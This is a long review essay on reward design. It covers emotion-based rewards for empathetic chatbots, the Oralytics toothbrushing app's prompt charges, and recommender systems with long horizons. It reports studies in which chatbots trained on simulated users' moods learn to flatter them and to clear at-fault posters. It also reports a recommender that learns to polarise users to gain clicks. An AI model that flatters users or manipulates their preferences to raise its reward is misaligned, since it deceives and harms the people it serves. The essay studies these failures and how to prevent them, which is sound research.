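Researchers rewarded chatbots for users' emotions well before the current generation of language models. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained small dialogue models on 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots. The rewards included positive sentiment in the user's reply, a change from negative to positive sentiment, conversation length, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha".

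The value estimate covered single words, each of which was an action. Some of the models maximised reward alone and soon produced near-nonsense. They asked a question every turn and used the maximum number of words, because questions and length both earned reward. Jaques and colleagues prevented this by adding a term for every word:

log p − log π

where *p* is the probability of the word under the original language model and π its probability under the new policy. A word that the original model would almost never have used therefore costs a lot. Models trained with this term wrote plausible sentences, and they became more cheerful, polite and supportive.

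The researchers also trained a separate model on each reward and asked crowd workers to rate each model on five seven-point scales. The model rewarded for sentiment had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35, followed by the models rewarded for conversation length (13.6) and laughter (13.0). The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. According to a footnote, the trained models drew more positive language from users than the original language model did, but users did not rate them higher for quality.

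*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces real users with simulated ones. A language model plays 500 invented people, each with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot in training, this model reasons about how the person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to zero. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

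A 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, improved its score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of the same kind, and the share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Its mathematics score dropped only slightly. However, the same language model simulated the users in both training and testing, so the result shows that the chatbot learned to please this simulator. The training instructions also gave the chatbot's aim as improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to them, and did not mention solving the friend's problem.

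In line with that aim, the trained model praised the simulated user and expressed deep empathy much more often, and it still rarely gave advice or analyzed the problem. Under the best training setup, though, its advice went from lowering the user's mood to raising it. The model may have learned to wait until advice was welcome. Wang and colleagues also tried a more reserved simulated user who accepted fewer suggestions, and the model trained with that user scored 66.4 instead of 79.2. It became worse at proposing solutions, probably because few conversations reached a point where a suggestion was appropriate.

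Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, kept the emotion reward but changed which conversations the chatbot practises on. Their system favours those in which it currently succeeds about half the time, because they provide both successes and failures to learn from. A newer model of similar size rose from 53.9 to 79.2, about 7 points more than with evenly distributed practice. Training is more efficient, but it still targets the simulated user's mood.

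The timing of the reward has a larger effect on whether a chatbot says things that might upset the user. In two invented conversations, a user's emotion score starts at 50. In the first, the chatbot raises a painful subject, and her score falls to 30 and then climbs to 80. In the second, the chatbot only soothes her, and her score rises to 60 and then to 65.

| What the system adds up | Painful subject | Soothing |
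|---|---|---|
| Final score only, as in RLVER | 80 | 65 |
| Score after each reply | 110 | 125 |
| Change after each reply, γ = 1 | +30 | +15 |
| Change after each reply, γ = 0.5 | +5 | +12.5 |

A system that adds up a user's emotional score after every reply will favor soothing them over raising a painful subject. *MICA* (2026) instead rewards the change in score, because scoring the user's current state can credit a poor reply given when they already feel well and undervalue a good one given when they feel terrible. With this reward, raising a painful subject can also earn more in total if the user feels better by the end, unless the discount factor is low. *EIBench* (2026) similarly rewards each turn that makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, but still judges success by the final outcome alone. All of these scores stop when the conversation does, so they can only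 penalize raising a subject that hurts today and helps next week.

Other designs change what counts as a good emotional response. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) rewards emotional support and help with thinking separately, and weights the two rewards by what the user seems to need at that turn. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one person may want reassurance first, then understanding and finally guidance, so a fixed scoring rule will be wrong for part of the conversation. Both designs could leave more room for advice than RLVER does.

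*Echo-N1* (2025), a companionship model, adds a reward for a captivating, human-like style to its reward for empathy. The style reward may make people enjoy the conversation more, but it is closer to engagement than to wellbeing. *Self-EmoQ* (2026) treats emotion as the action, using a value estimate to choose which emotion its synthetic voice will express.

### Does rewarding happiness produce flattery?

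The obvious objection to all these rewards is that there are easier ways to make people sound happy than helping them. A chatbot can flatter them, avoid subjects that upset them, or change how they express themselves without changing how they feel.

The evidence for flattery is good. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested it in RLVER's training environment, where 24.6% of the simulated users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained the same small model with that share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, then gave each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

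Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but it rose by about 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix. Explicitly asking the model to tell them if they were wrong made little difference for posters. In the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, the model cleared posters who asked this 11 points more often than before training, compared with 13 points for those who didn't.

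A minority can have this effect if clearing them raises scores enough. Suppose clearing a validation-seeker raises her final score by 30, while clearing anyone else lowers theirs by 5. If the policy can't tell them apart, it gains by clearing everyone once more than one user in seven is a validation-seeker. Wrongly clearing someone will lower the score less when the fault is less obvious, so the model should gradually become more lenient as the share of validation-seekers grows. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern, with the model distinguishing at-fault from innocent posters as well as before but clearing both more readily.

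They also replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation by a model that was not told what the user wanted. Among posters who had asked for honesty, the difference between having no validation-seekers and having 50% shrank only from 17 points to 13. The rating model still had access to how pleased the users sounded, so dropping the explicit emotion score does not remove the problem. Common tests of sycophancy, or unjustified agreement, barely detected the change.

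The users were simulated and the model was small, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six they could evaluate were more likely than the models they were built from to clear at-fault posters who asked for honesty, although the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, even without an emotion reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to imitate warmer versions of ordinary answers. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Three of the models were given the same training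 with cold answers instead, and did about as well as the originals or better. A distress-aware chatbot may therefore give its least accurate answers to the users who most need its help.

There is less evidence that these systems avoid hard subjects. Advice was rare after RLVER training, but it was also rare before, and nobody told the simulated users anything they would be glad to have heard a month later. The table of two conversations shows a clear incentive to avoid hard subjects, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the systems did so.

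Changes in expression are even harder to detect. Jaques and colleagues' models drew more positive words from users but not better ratings, as one would expect if the reward had diverged from what users thought. But the researchers did not ask users how they felt. Users may also adapt. If the chatbot in the earlier example pauses whenever someone sounds upset, a lonely person who wants to keep talking has a reason to write cheerfully. Her recorded distress would fall, and the detector would be more likely to miss times when she needed help.

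### What might prevent it

One proposal is to penalise replies that echo the user's emotions. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests the reward

R = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

where similarity compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply. An identical tone would cost 0.07, and any similarity below 0.3 is free, so the system gains nothing by contradicting the user's mood. Keerthana and Gupta would measure almost the reverse. Their "emotional alignment" score counts the share of steps at which the user's emotion and the action have the same sign, positive or negative.

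Neither rule targets the flattery itself. A calm, neutral reply assuring someone that her cruel message to her sister was justified would escape the penalty, while a delighted reply to somebody's good news would incur it. Anderson and colleagues make a better distinction, between supporting a person emotionally and endorsing her view of the facts or of what is right. Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that a system can separate the two. Of 52 replies that a human annotator found warm but that also named the poster's fault, the automated judges counted only 7 as clearing the poster of blame.

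Rewarding that separation has proved difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising endorsement in several ways, but the results varied with the random starting point of training. One version removed endorsement completely in one run, partly in another and not at all in a third. They recommend checking the mix of users before training and perhaps adding simulated users who reward the model for challenging them. That seems sensible, since the mix had a consistent effect.

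Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them. Zhang and colleagues' results partially support this idea. When the model could see each user's goal during training, it largely stopped flattering people who had not asked for it, and the rise in flattery among those who asked for honesty shrank to about 3 points. But it told at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were. A choice of roles would protect people who want honesty but expose the rest to more flattery.

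They also suggest judging whole conversations by later outcomes such as regret or clarity. Their example is someone who asks for weeks whether an ambiguous romantic interest likes her. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer each time, but the repeated reassurance delays an honest look at the situation. To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers could score behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. This would take the fewest resources, but researchers would first have to show that the scores predict the outcomes. Using a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome would take more resources, and comparing complete histories would take the most.

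### When distress is part of getting better

Penalizing a user's distress can make a system less likely to help with experiences that can be both distressing and worthwhile, such as grieving, talking honestly about drinking, or driving for the first time after a car crash.

Suppose a user is afraid to drive. If the system leaves her alone, she stays in the neutral state, which gives a reward of 0.6 per step. A course of exercises would distress her for five steps, with zero reward, and then bring her to a better state with a reward of 1.2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the exercises are worth about 7.1 and leaving her alone is worth 6, so the system offers the exercises. If the reward function also includes a penalty of 0.6 per distressed step, slightly more than was needed to protect the distressed user in the earlier example, the value of the exercises falls to about 4.6 and the system withholds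 them.

| Discount factor | Cost needed to protect the distressed user | Highest cost that still allows the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 11 |

No single penalty gives the right result for both users when γ = 0.9, but a wide range of penalties does when γ = 0.99, because the benefit of driving again outlasts the distress. A higher discount factor helps only if the system can learn about that benefit, which a chatbot can't do if its reward ends with the conversation.

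The alternative is to use emotion mainly as an input. If the state records that she agreed to the exercises and that fear is expected during them, the system can penalize only distress that exceeds what the plan allows or lasts longer than it should. A limit on severe distress also encourages flattery less than a reward for happiness does, because cheering up someone who is already well within the limit doesn't increase the reward. The plan has to come from her or a clinician working with her, because an emotion detector registers the same fear whether the exercises are working or failing.

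## How do health apps charge for the delayed cost of a prompt?

A reminder from a health app may help today, but users often start to ignore reminders if they get too many. A designer who wants the app to send fewer reminders has to account for that later loss in the reward function. Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, is an unusually well-documented example.

Researchers at Harvard, UCLA and other universities developed Oralytics for people at risk of dental disease. Each user gets a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush and an app that can send a prompt before their usual morning and evening brushing times. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, the prompts are about winning a gift for oneself or for a charity, feedback on past brushing, and dental education. Users are very unlikely to get the same message twice, so if they tire of the prompts, it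 is probably because of the number of interruptions.

### Why the algorithm looks only one step ahead

Oralytics uses a bandit algorithm, which considers only the immediate reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that full reinforcement learning would seem to suit the problem better, because a prompt today can change how a user responds tomorrow. But each person's 70 days in the trial provide only 140 decisions to learn from, and brushing is very irregular. In an earlier study that the team used for its design, people skipped 53% of sessions.

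With so little data, a poor estimate of a prompt's later effects can be worse than none. Suppose a prompt would add 15 seconds of good brushing now and reduce later brushing by 5 seconds, so the app should send it. If the algorithm's estimate of the later loss has a standard deviation of 30 seconds, that estimate will exceed 15 about 37% of the time, and the algorithm will wrongly withhold the prompt. An algorithm that assumes no later loss will correctly send it every time. Trella and colleagues describe a bandit as the extreme case of lowering the discount factor, where it reaches zero. A bandit is also simpler and more stable, which matters in a registered clinical trial because researchers should not change the algorithm halfway through.

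The drawback is that a bandit never saves a prompt for later. The Oralytics algorithm tracks how many prompts a user has had recently, so it can learn that prompts work less well after a week with many of them. It would then send fewer, but only after the user had begun to ignore them.

### The reward and its two charges

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, dealt with this by keeping the bandit and changing its reward. They start from brushing quality, Q, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number of seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap removes any reward for getting people to brush for far too long. The reward is then

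R = Q − C

where C is a charge for sending a prompt. If the app sends nothing, C is zero. If it sends a prompt,

C = ξ₁ × [1 if B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5, otherwise 0] + ξ₂ × [1 if Ā > 0.8, otherwise 0].

B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week's 14 decisions, and Ā is the share of those decisions at which she got a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions, so that each decision counts 13/14 as much as the next one. If she got six prompts that week, Ā is about 0.56 if all six came in the last three days and about 0.31 if they all came in the first three.

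The first charge, ξ₁, applies to people who already brush well, meaning for longer than 111 seconds (the median brushing time in an earlier study), and have had prompts more than about half the time. The second charge, ξ₂, applies to anyone who has had prompts more than about 80% of the time. The prompt threshold is lower for good brushers because the team expected them to find prompts annoying sooner. With the values the team eventually used, ξ₁ = 80 and ξ₂ = 40, the charges are as follows.

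| Average brushing quality | Recent share of prompts | Charge for another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.6 | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 0.6 | 80 |
| 100 seconds | 0.85 | 40 |
| 120 seconds | 0.85 | 120 |

HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, also has a term for the delayed effects of its prompts. Liao and colleagues introduced this term in 2019. According to Trella and colleagues, it depends only on earlier prompts, not on how the user has been doing. Two people with the same recent prompts would therefore get the same penalty, even if one walked every day and the other hardly moved.

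R is a surrogate reward, which means the algorithm learns from it but the team still judges success by Q alone. The charge therefore differs from the previous section's penalties for distress, because annoyance counts only if it leads to worse brushing later. If a user finds the prompts maddening but brushes just as well, the app is no less successful by the team's measure.

### How the charge replaces a value estimate

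An algorithm that looked ahead would send a prompt when

gain in Q now > γ × (value of the user's future without the prompt − value with it).

The Bellman equation splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the situation it leads to. A prompt is therefore worth sending when the immediate reward it adds exceeds the future value it loses. Twitter's threshold for sending a notification came from the same comparison. A standard bandit in effect treats the lost future value as zero. A bandit that maximises Q − C sends a prompt when the gain in Q exceeds C, so C takes the place of that loss. If C equalled the loss in every situation, the bandit would make the same decisions as an algorithm that looked ahead perfectly.

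O'Brien and colleagues tried to estimate the future values at Twitter from logs. The Oralytics team instead chose the form of C, the penalty for a prompt's delayed effects, by judgement, and Trella and colleagues call it a "crude proxy". One limitation is that C can't be negative, so it can't give a bonus to a prompt that improves someone's future by helping her form a habit.

### Choosing the size of the charges

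The team chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation. They modelled each participant in an earlier brushing study as a simulated user, but that study had sent no prompts, so they had to assume how much a prompt would help and how users tire of prompts. When a simulated user passes either limit in the charge, the effect of a prompt falls for the next week to 80% of its previous size, to half, or to nothing, depending on the version of the simulator. After that week, the user recovers if she is back within the limits, and otherwise the effect shrinks again.

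In the 2022 simulations, having no penalty for prompts gave the worst results in every version, both for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. But the simulated users tire at exactly the thresholds where the penalty begins, so the results show only that the penalty works if the team is right about when people tire, not whether real users tire at those points, or at all.

Larger charges worked better when users tired severely of prompts. When users tired only slightly, the best value of the charge ξ₁ for the average user was zero, because good brushers gained more from extra prompts than they lost. The team chose 100 for both charges as a compromise.

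A pilot with nine people then suggested instead that no charge was needed, because those who had recently had more prompts brushed for longer. But the same data also implied that sending a prompt made brushing worse, which the team considered nonsensical, so they didn't trust the pilot very much. They lowered the charges to 80 and 40, which still did well in new simulations with 12 versions of the simulated world. This was a sensible response to conflicting evidence, but the final figures are partly a matter of judgement.

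The charges are also very large. If someone would average more than 111 seconds without a prompt, a prompt can add at most 69 seconds on average before reaching the cap of 180, which is less than the charge of 80. Realistic gains are much smaller. In the new simulations, doubling the assumed effect of prompts raised average brushing quality by only about 5 to 8 seconds. So once the first charge applies, it works more like a limit on prompts than a deduction that a useful enough prompt could outweigh.

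Two features of the algorithm soften the charge's effect. First, the algorithm chooses at random whether to send each prompt and keeps the probability between 20% and 80%, so that researchers can analyse the effects afterwards. Even a very large charge therefore leaves a 20% chance of a prompt. Second, the algorithm fits a linear model to the reward minus the charge. This model can't reproduce a sudden jump from 0 to 80, so it spreads the jump out, and a charge that applies only above a threshold may also discourage prompts just below it.

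### When the charge is wrong

Suppose again that a prompt would add 15 seconds of good brushing now, and that the algorithm sends a prompt only when the gain is greater than the charge. If the charge is 20 seconds, the algorithm withholds the prompt. If the true later loss is only 5 seconds, withholding it leaves the user with 10 fewer seconds of good brushing overall.

Now suppose the charge is 10 seconds and the true later loss is 30. The algorithm sends the prompt, and the user gains 15 seconds today but loses 30 later, a net loss of 15.

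The charge can be approximate. If the immediate gain is 15 and the true loss is 5, any charge below 15 leads to the right decision. An error matters only when the charge and the true loss fall on opposite sides of the immediate gain. A rough charge is therefore good enough for prompts that are clearly worth sending or clearly not, but it can easily lead to the wrong decision in close cases. Each of those mistakes does little harm, but the harm adds up if they happen twice a day for ten weeks.

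It is harder to find one charge that suits everybody. Suppose all users gain 15 seconds from a prompt, but some lose 5 later and the rest lose 30. A charge of 20 withholds the prompt from everyone, including those who would have been 10 seconds better off. A charge of 10 sends it to everyone. If *s* is the share of users who lose 30, the average result of sending is

10(1 − s) − 15s = 10 − 25s.

Sending prompts to everyone is better than sending them to no one as long as fewer than 40% of users tire of them easily. If 30% do, for example, the average gain is 2.5 seconds, but those users lose 15 seconds each. Oralytics distinguishes users by their recent brushing and prompts, which helps only if these predict who tires easily.

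Of the two errors, sending too many prompts is easier to notice, because users may complain or delete the app. A user who would have benefited from one more prompt has no way of knowing that she missed it. Because Oralytics sends prompts at random, researchers can look for both errors by comparing how people brush in the days after a prompt with how they brush after no prompt. However, the differences may be too small to detect in such irregular data, the same problem that led the team to choose a bandit.

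### Why potential-based shaping is different

Designers often add extra rewards to help an algorithm learn faster, and these can change what it ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number, Φ(s), called its potential. Each time the system moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

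γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

These extra rewards cancel out over time. The system receives γΦ(s′) when it enters a state and loses Φ(s′) at the next step, which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). Only the starting state's potential remains, and the system's actions don't affect it, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose Φ is 10 for a user who is receptive to prompts and 4 for one who is tired of them, and γ = 0.9. The user is receptive now, but a prompt would tire her.

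| | Extra reward now | Discounted extra rewards later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the prompt | −6.4 | −3.6 | −10 |
| Send nothing | −1 | −9 | −10 |

For an algorithm that sums all future rewards, the two totals favor neither option, so its choice still depends only on brushing. Of the extra rewards, a bandit counts only those in the middle column, where sending looks worse by 5.4. The potentials would therefore act as a penalty of 5.4 on sending, which would be exactly right if they equalled the true values of the two states. But the team would have to know those values, and it lacked the data to estimate them.

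The charge in Oralytics, by contrast, has no later rebate. It is meant to change which policy earns the most reward, because the policy that maximises immediate brushing may be a bad one over ten weeks. The charge therefore wouldn't suit an algorithm that looks ahead. Suppose a prompt adds 15 seconds of brushing now and removes 10 later. A bandit with a charge of 10 calculates a net gain of 5 and correctly sends the prompt. An algorithm that already accounts for the later loss would subtract 10 twice, get −5 and withhold it. If the team moves to full reinforcement learning, it should remove the charge or replace it with a potential.

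### What happened in the trial

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from UCLA dental clinics. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 of them because an engineering fault had spoiled the data for the other seven. The algorithm used a single model for all participants, based on their pooled data, and updated once a week.

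The researchers examined what it had learned about 16 situations. To check that the patterns weren't just luck, they re-ran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts made no difference in the situation in question. Two of the patterns they highlight held up:

- Prompts helped in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly (about 28 seconds on average), had received prompts only 20% of the time and hadn't opened the app the day before.
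- They did not help in the morning for people who had been brushing well (about 100 seconds), had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app the day before.

The algorithm also appeared to have learned that prompts helped in a third situation, when a poor brusher who had already received several prompts got another in the morning, but the simulations produced similar results by chance. The first two findings fit the idea behind the charge, that prompts are worth more to people who brush badly and have had few. However, the algorithm estimates the reward after the charge is subtracted, so its estimates don't measure brushing alone.

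The trial provides little evidence of whether the charges were useful, because everyone had the same algorithm with the same charges. The charges also can't have applied very often. In three quarters of cases, recent brushing averaged about 100 seconds or less, and the recent share of prompts was about 45% or less, both below the thresholds. Perhaps the charges kept the number of prompts down, but the algorithm might have sent few anyway, since it is designed to send a prompt only about a third of the time when it expects no effect.

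Trella and colleagues left the main planned analysis of the trial for separate publication, so their papers on the algorithm don't report how much the prompts improved brushing or dental health.

In the toothbrushing trial that Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, the timing of the prompts was a bigger problem than their number. Participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app kept to these for all 70 days. The 69 participants received a prompt in 34.3% of the half-day periods. They also brushed in 1,808 of the periods with a prompt, but in 47.6% of those 1,808 they had brushed before the prompt arrived.

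A late prompt interrupts someone but can't improve the brushing it was meant for, and it makes prompts in general look less useful. If a prompt adds 15 seconds when it is on time and nothing when it is late, the average gain at that rate of lateness is about 8 seconds. With a charge of 10, the algorithm would withhold prompts that would be worth sending if they came on time. Better timing would reduce the burden and raise the benefit, whereas a higher charge would only reduce the number of prompts.

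### When the software fails

The charge protects users only while the algorithm is choosing their prompts. Every morning the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of a participant's time in the trial, which her phone could use if a new one didn't arrive. The algorithm set the first two weeks of the schedule, and after that each prompt had a fixed 50% chance. The algorithm's server went down twice, affecting 23 people in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024, and the saved schedules kept the trial going. If an outage had lasted more than two weeks, the charge would have stopped applying, and a good brusher would have received prompts about half the time, the threshold at which the team expected her to tire of them.

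*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault early in the trial. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system didn't wait long enough for the algorithm's schedules and sent blank ones to some participants. Those participants got no prompts until staff noticed, which is the same effect an extremely high charge would have had.

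The same paper covers MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use among young adults. On the first day of its trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm wasn't updated, and one person got the decision meant for someone else. MiWaves also checked automatically whether anyone had been assigned too many or too few prompts over seven days. Oralytics staff made similar checks by hand, and neither team found anyone who had. Such checks are useful alongside a penalty for prompting in the reward, because they work even when the reward is badly designed or the algorithm has crashed.

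### The follow-up trial

A randomised trial of a new version of Oralytics is under way, and people can enrol only by invitation, according to Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. The trial will test whether the app gets people to brush more consistently for two minutes twice a day, covering all four quarters of the mouth.

The new version learns when each person tends to brush and adjusts the timing of its prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues report early results for the 20 participants who had finished by 20 April 2026. Of the new prompt times, 58.8% fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times participants had supplied. The timing improved, but the results don't show that anyone brushed better.

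The follow-up trial doesn't test the charge, because the charge doesn't affect whether the app sends a prompt. According to Gullapalli and colleagues, the app sends one with a fixed probability of 50% at each of the two daily decisions. The trial could show that the app improves brushing, but not whether 80 and 40 were good values for the charge.

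## Can an objective that favours the long run harm users?

The penalty in Oralytics's reward function stands in for later losses that a bandit algorithm can't estimate. Designers with more data often prefer a system that optimizes reward over a longer period. This works if harming users eventually lowers the reward. But a longer horizon makes things worse if harming users raises the reward, because the system can then increase its reward by changing the user.

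### When looking ahead helps and when it backfires

Clickbait is the standard example used to argue for a longer horizon. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first, but it leaves users disillusioned and less responsive to later recommendations. A system that maximises only the next reward always picks clickbait, while one that plans several steps ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

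In their other main example, a longer horizon has the opposite effect. At each step, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. But one exposure turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores each conspiracy theory at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns more than converting him (20 against 0), but over three steps, converting him earns more (100 against 30).

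More generally, suppose that changing a user costs the system K in reward on the step when it happens and gains it g on every later step. Changing the user pays if

1/(1 − γ) > 1 + K/g,

where the left side is the effective horizon again, but the system's instead of the user's. For Bob, K is 110 and g is 90, so the system converts him if it looks more than about 2.2 steps ahead, which means a γ above 0.55. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of simple models in which the change is permanent. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile, however much it costs at first.

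The gain can come from users who have become dependent, or from users who are easier to please, perhaps because their tastes have become narrower and more predictable. In the earlier example, the chatbot with γ = 0.9 increased its long-run reward by upsetting calm users. With γ below 0.6, it would have left them calm.

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) raised this worry early, in *Unknowable Manipulators*. They compared a feed algorithm to a bar owner who gives out free salted snacks to make customers thirsty. An algorithm that earns money from energy-drink adverts might similarly learn, over a long enough horizon, to keep students up at night.

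A designer can't prevent harm to users just by choosing the right horizon. A short horizon permits clickbait, and lengthening it enough to rule out clickbait also permits influence that takes many steps.

### Simulated users whose opinions change

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would learn this kind of influence by itself. They call it "user tampering" when a system changes people's preferences or opinions to increase engagement. They count a system as tampering if it ever recommends something it wouldn't have learned to recommend if its choices had no effect on users' preferences.

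In their simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever she sees a right-wing article, she becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing articles. The system's only data are its past recommendations and users' clicks.

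It learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they clicked more often than before. With right-wing users it did the same with left and right swapped. It didn't try this on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their views.

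Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the left-wing user to the maximum. The system would then get, on average, 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the other 22, or 17.3 in total, compared with 12 if it showed her only left-wing articles. In a session of ten articles, the same strategy would get 2.3 clicks instead of 4. Polarising her produces more clicks only in sessions of 15 articles or more.

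A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was about as good. But the crude policy showed each user about three opposing articles during its random phase, so some of its reward may also come from polarisation.

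The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulated users. They based it on studies of people who saw opposing views on social media, but simplified it heavily. The simulation shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis on a similar simulation, is even weaker evidence because its author designed the rewards to encourage manipulation.

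### Penalising changes in preferences

If a system has an incentive to change users, the designer could penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before deploying a new system. They train a model on past users' choices to estimate what each person prefers and how recommendations change those preferences. They then simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new system.

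To decide which changes are suspect, the researchers score the items users choose against three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised system maximises the sum of all three scores, so it gains little from giving people a taste for items they would initially have disliked.

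The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they held certain preferences, which gave the system an incentive to shift them toward those preferences.

| System | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
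| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system got more engagement than the short-sighted one (the first column of scores), but it led users to items that they would have rejected at the start. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely solved the problem for the far-sighted system. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept willingly.

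Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned model instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one. However, the model estimated a total score of 7.17 for an unpenalised system trained on simulated users, when the true score was 3.36. An audit of this kind might therefore correctly identify the worse system but greatly understate how bad it is.

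The penalty also can't distinguish manipulation from education. Someone who discovers a love of jazz through a recommender has moved away from both her initial preferences and the ones that random recommendations would have given her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. Users would lose benefits without knowing it, as they would if a penalty for prompts were set too high.

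### Retention and dependence

Companies often treat retention as a safer goal than clicks because they assume people don't return to something that harms them. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tests this goal in a toy society where people repeatedly play a game with their neighbours, and each person either cooperates or cheats. Anyone with a cheating neighbour can ask a recommender for a new one, and people tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. One recommender learns to maximise the number of requests, and another learns to maximise the number of people who cooperate in the end.

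A recommender can get more requests by recommending people who cheat, since each bad match sends the user back for another. The recommenders that maximised requests generally left few people cooperating, except in a society of 30, where about half cooperated.

Carvalho calls the number of requests "user retention", but it is closer to a measure of dissatisfaction, as if a dating app counted every failed date as a success. Users in this experiment also can't leave. Carvalho did let users switch between recommenders in a version that replaced the trained recommenders with simple fixed rules. There, a rule that recommended cooperators spread from 10% of users to just over half, and cooperation reached 47%, compared with 6% when everyone used the rule that stood for maximising engagement. Competition protected users here because they could see who was doing better and copy them, so it would help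 less if the harm were slow or hidden.

Hidden harm is central to a model by Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, in which user and recommender both learn. The user combines habit, which repeats what has paid off before, with planning, which works out where each action leads. If β is the weight on planning, the user values an action at

β × (value by planning) + (1 − β) × (value by habit).

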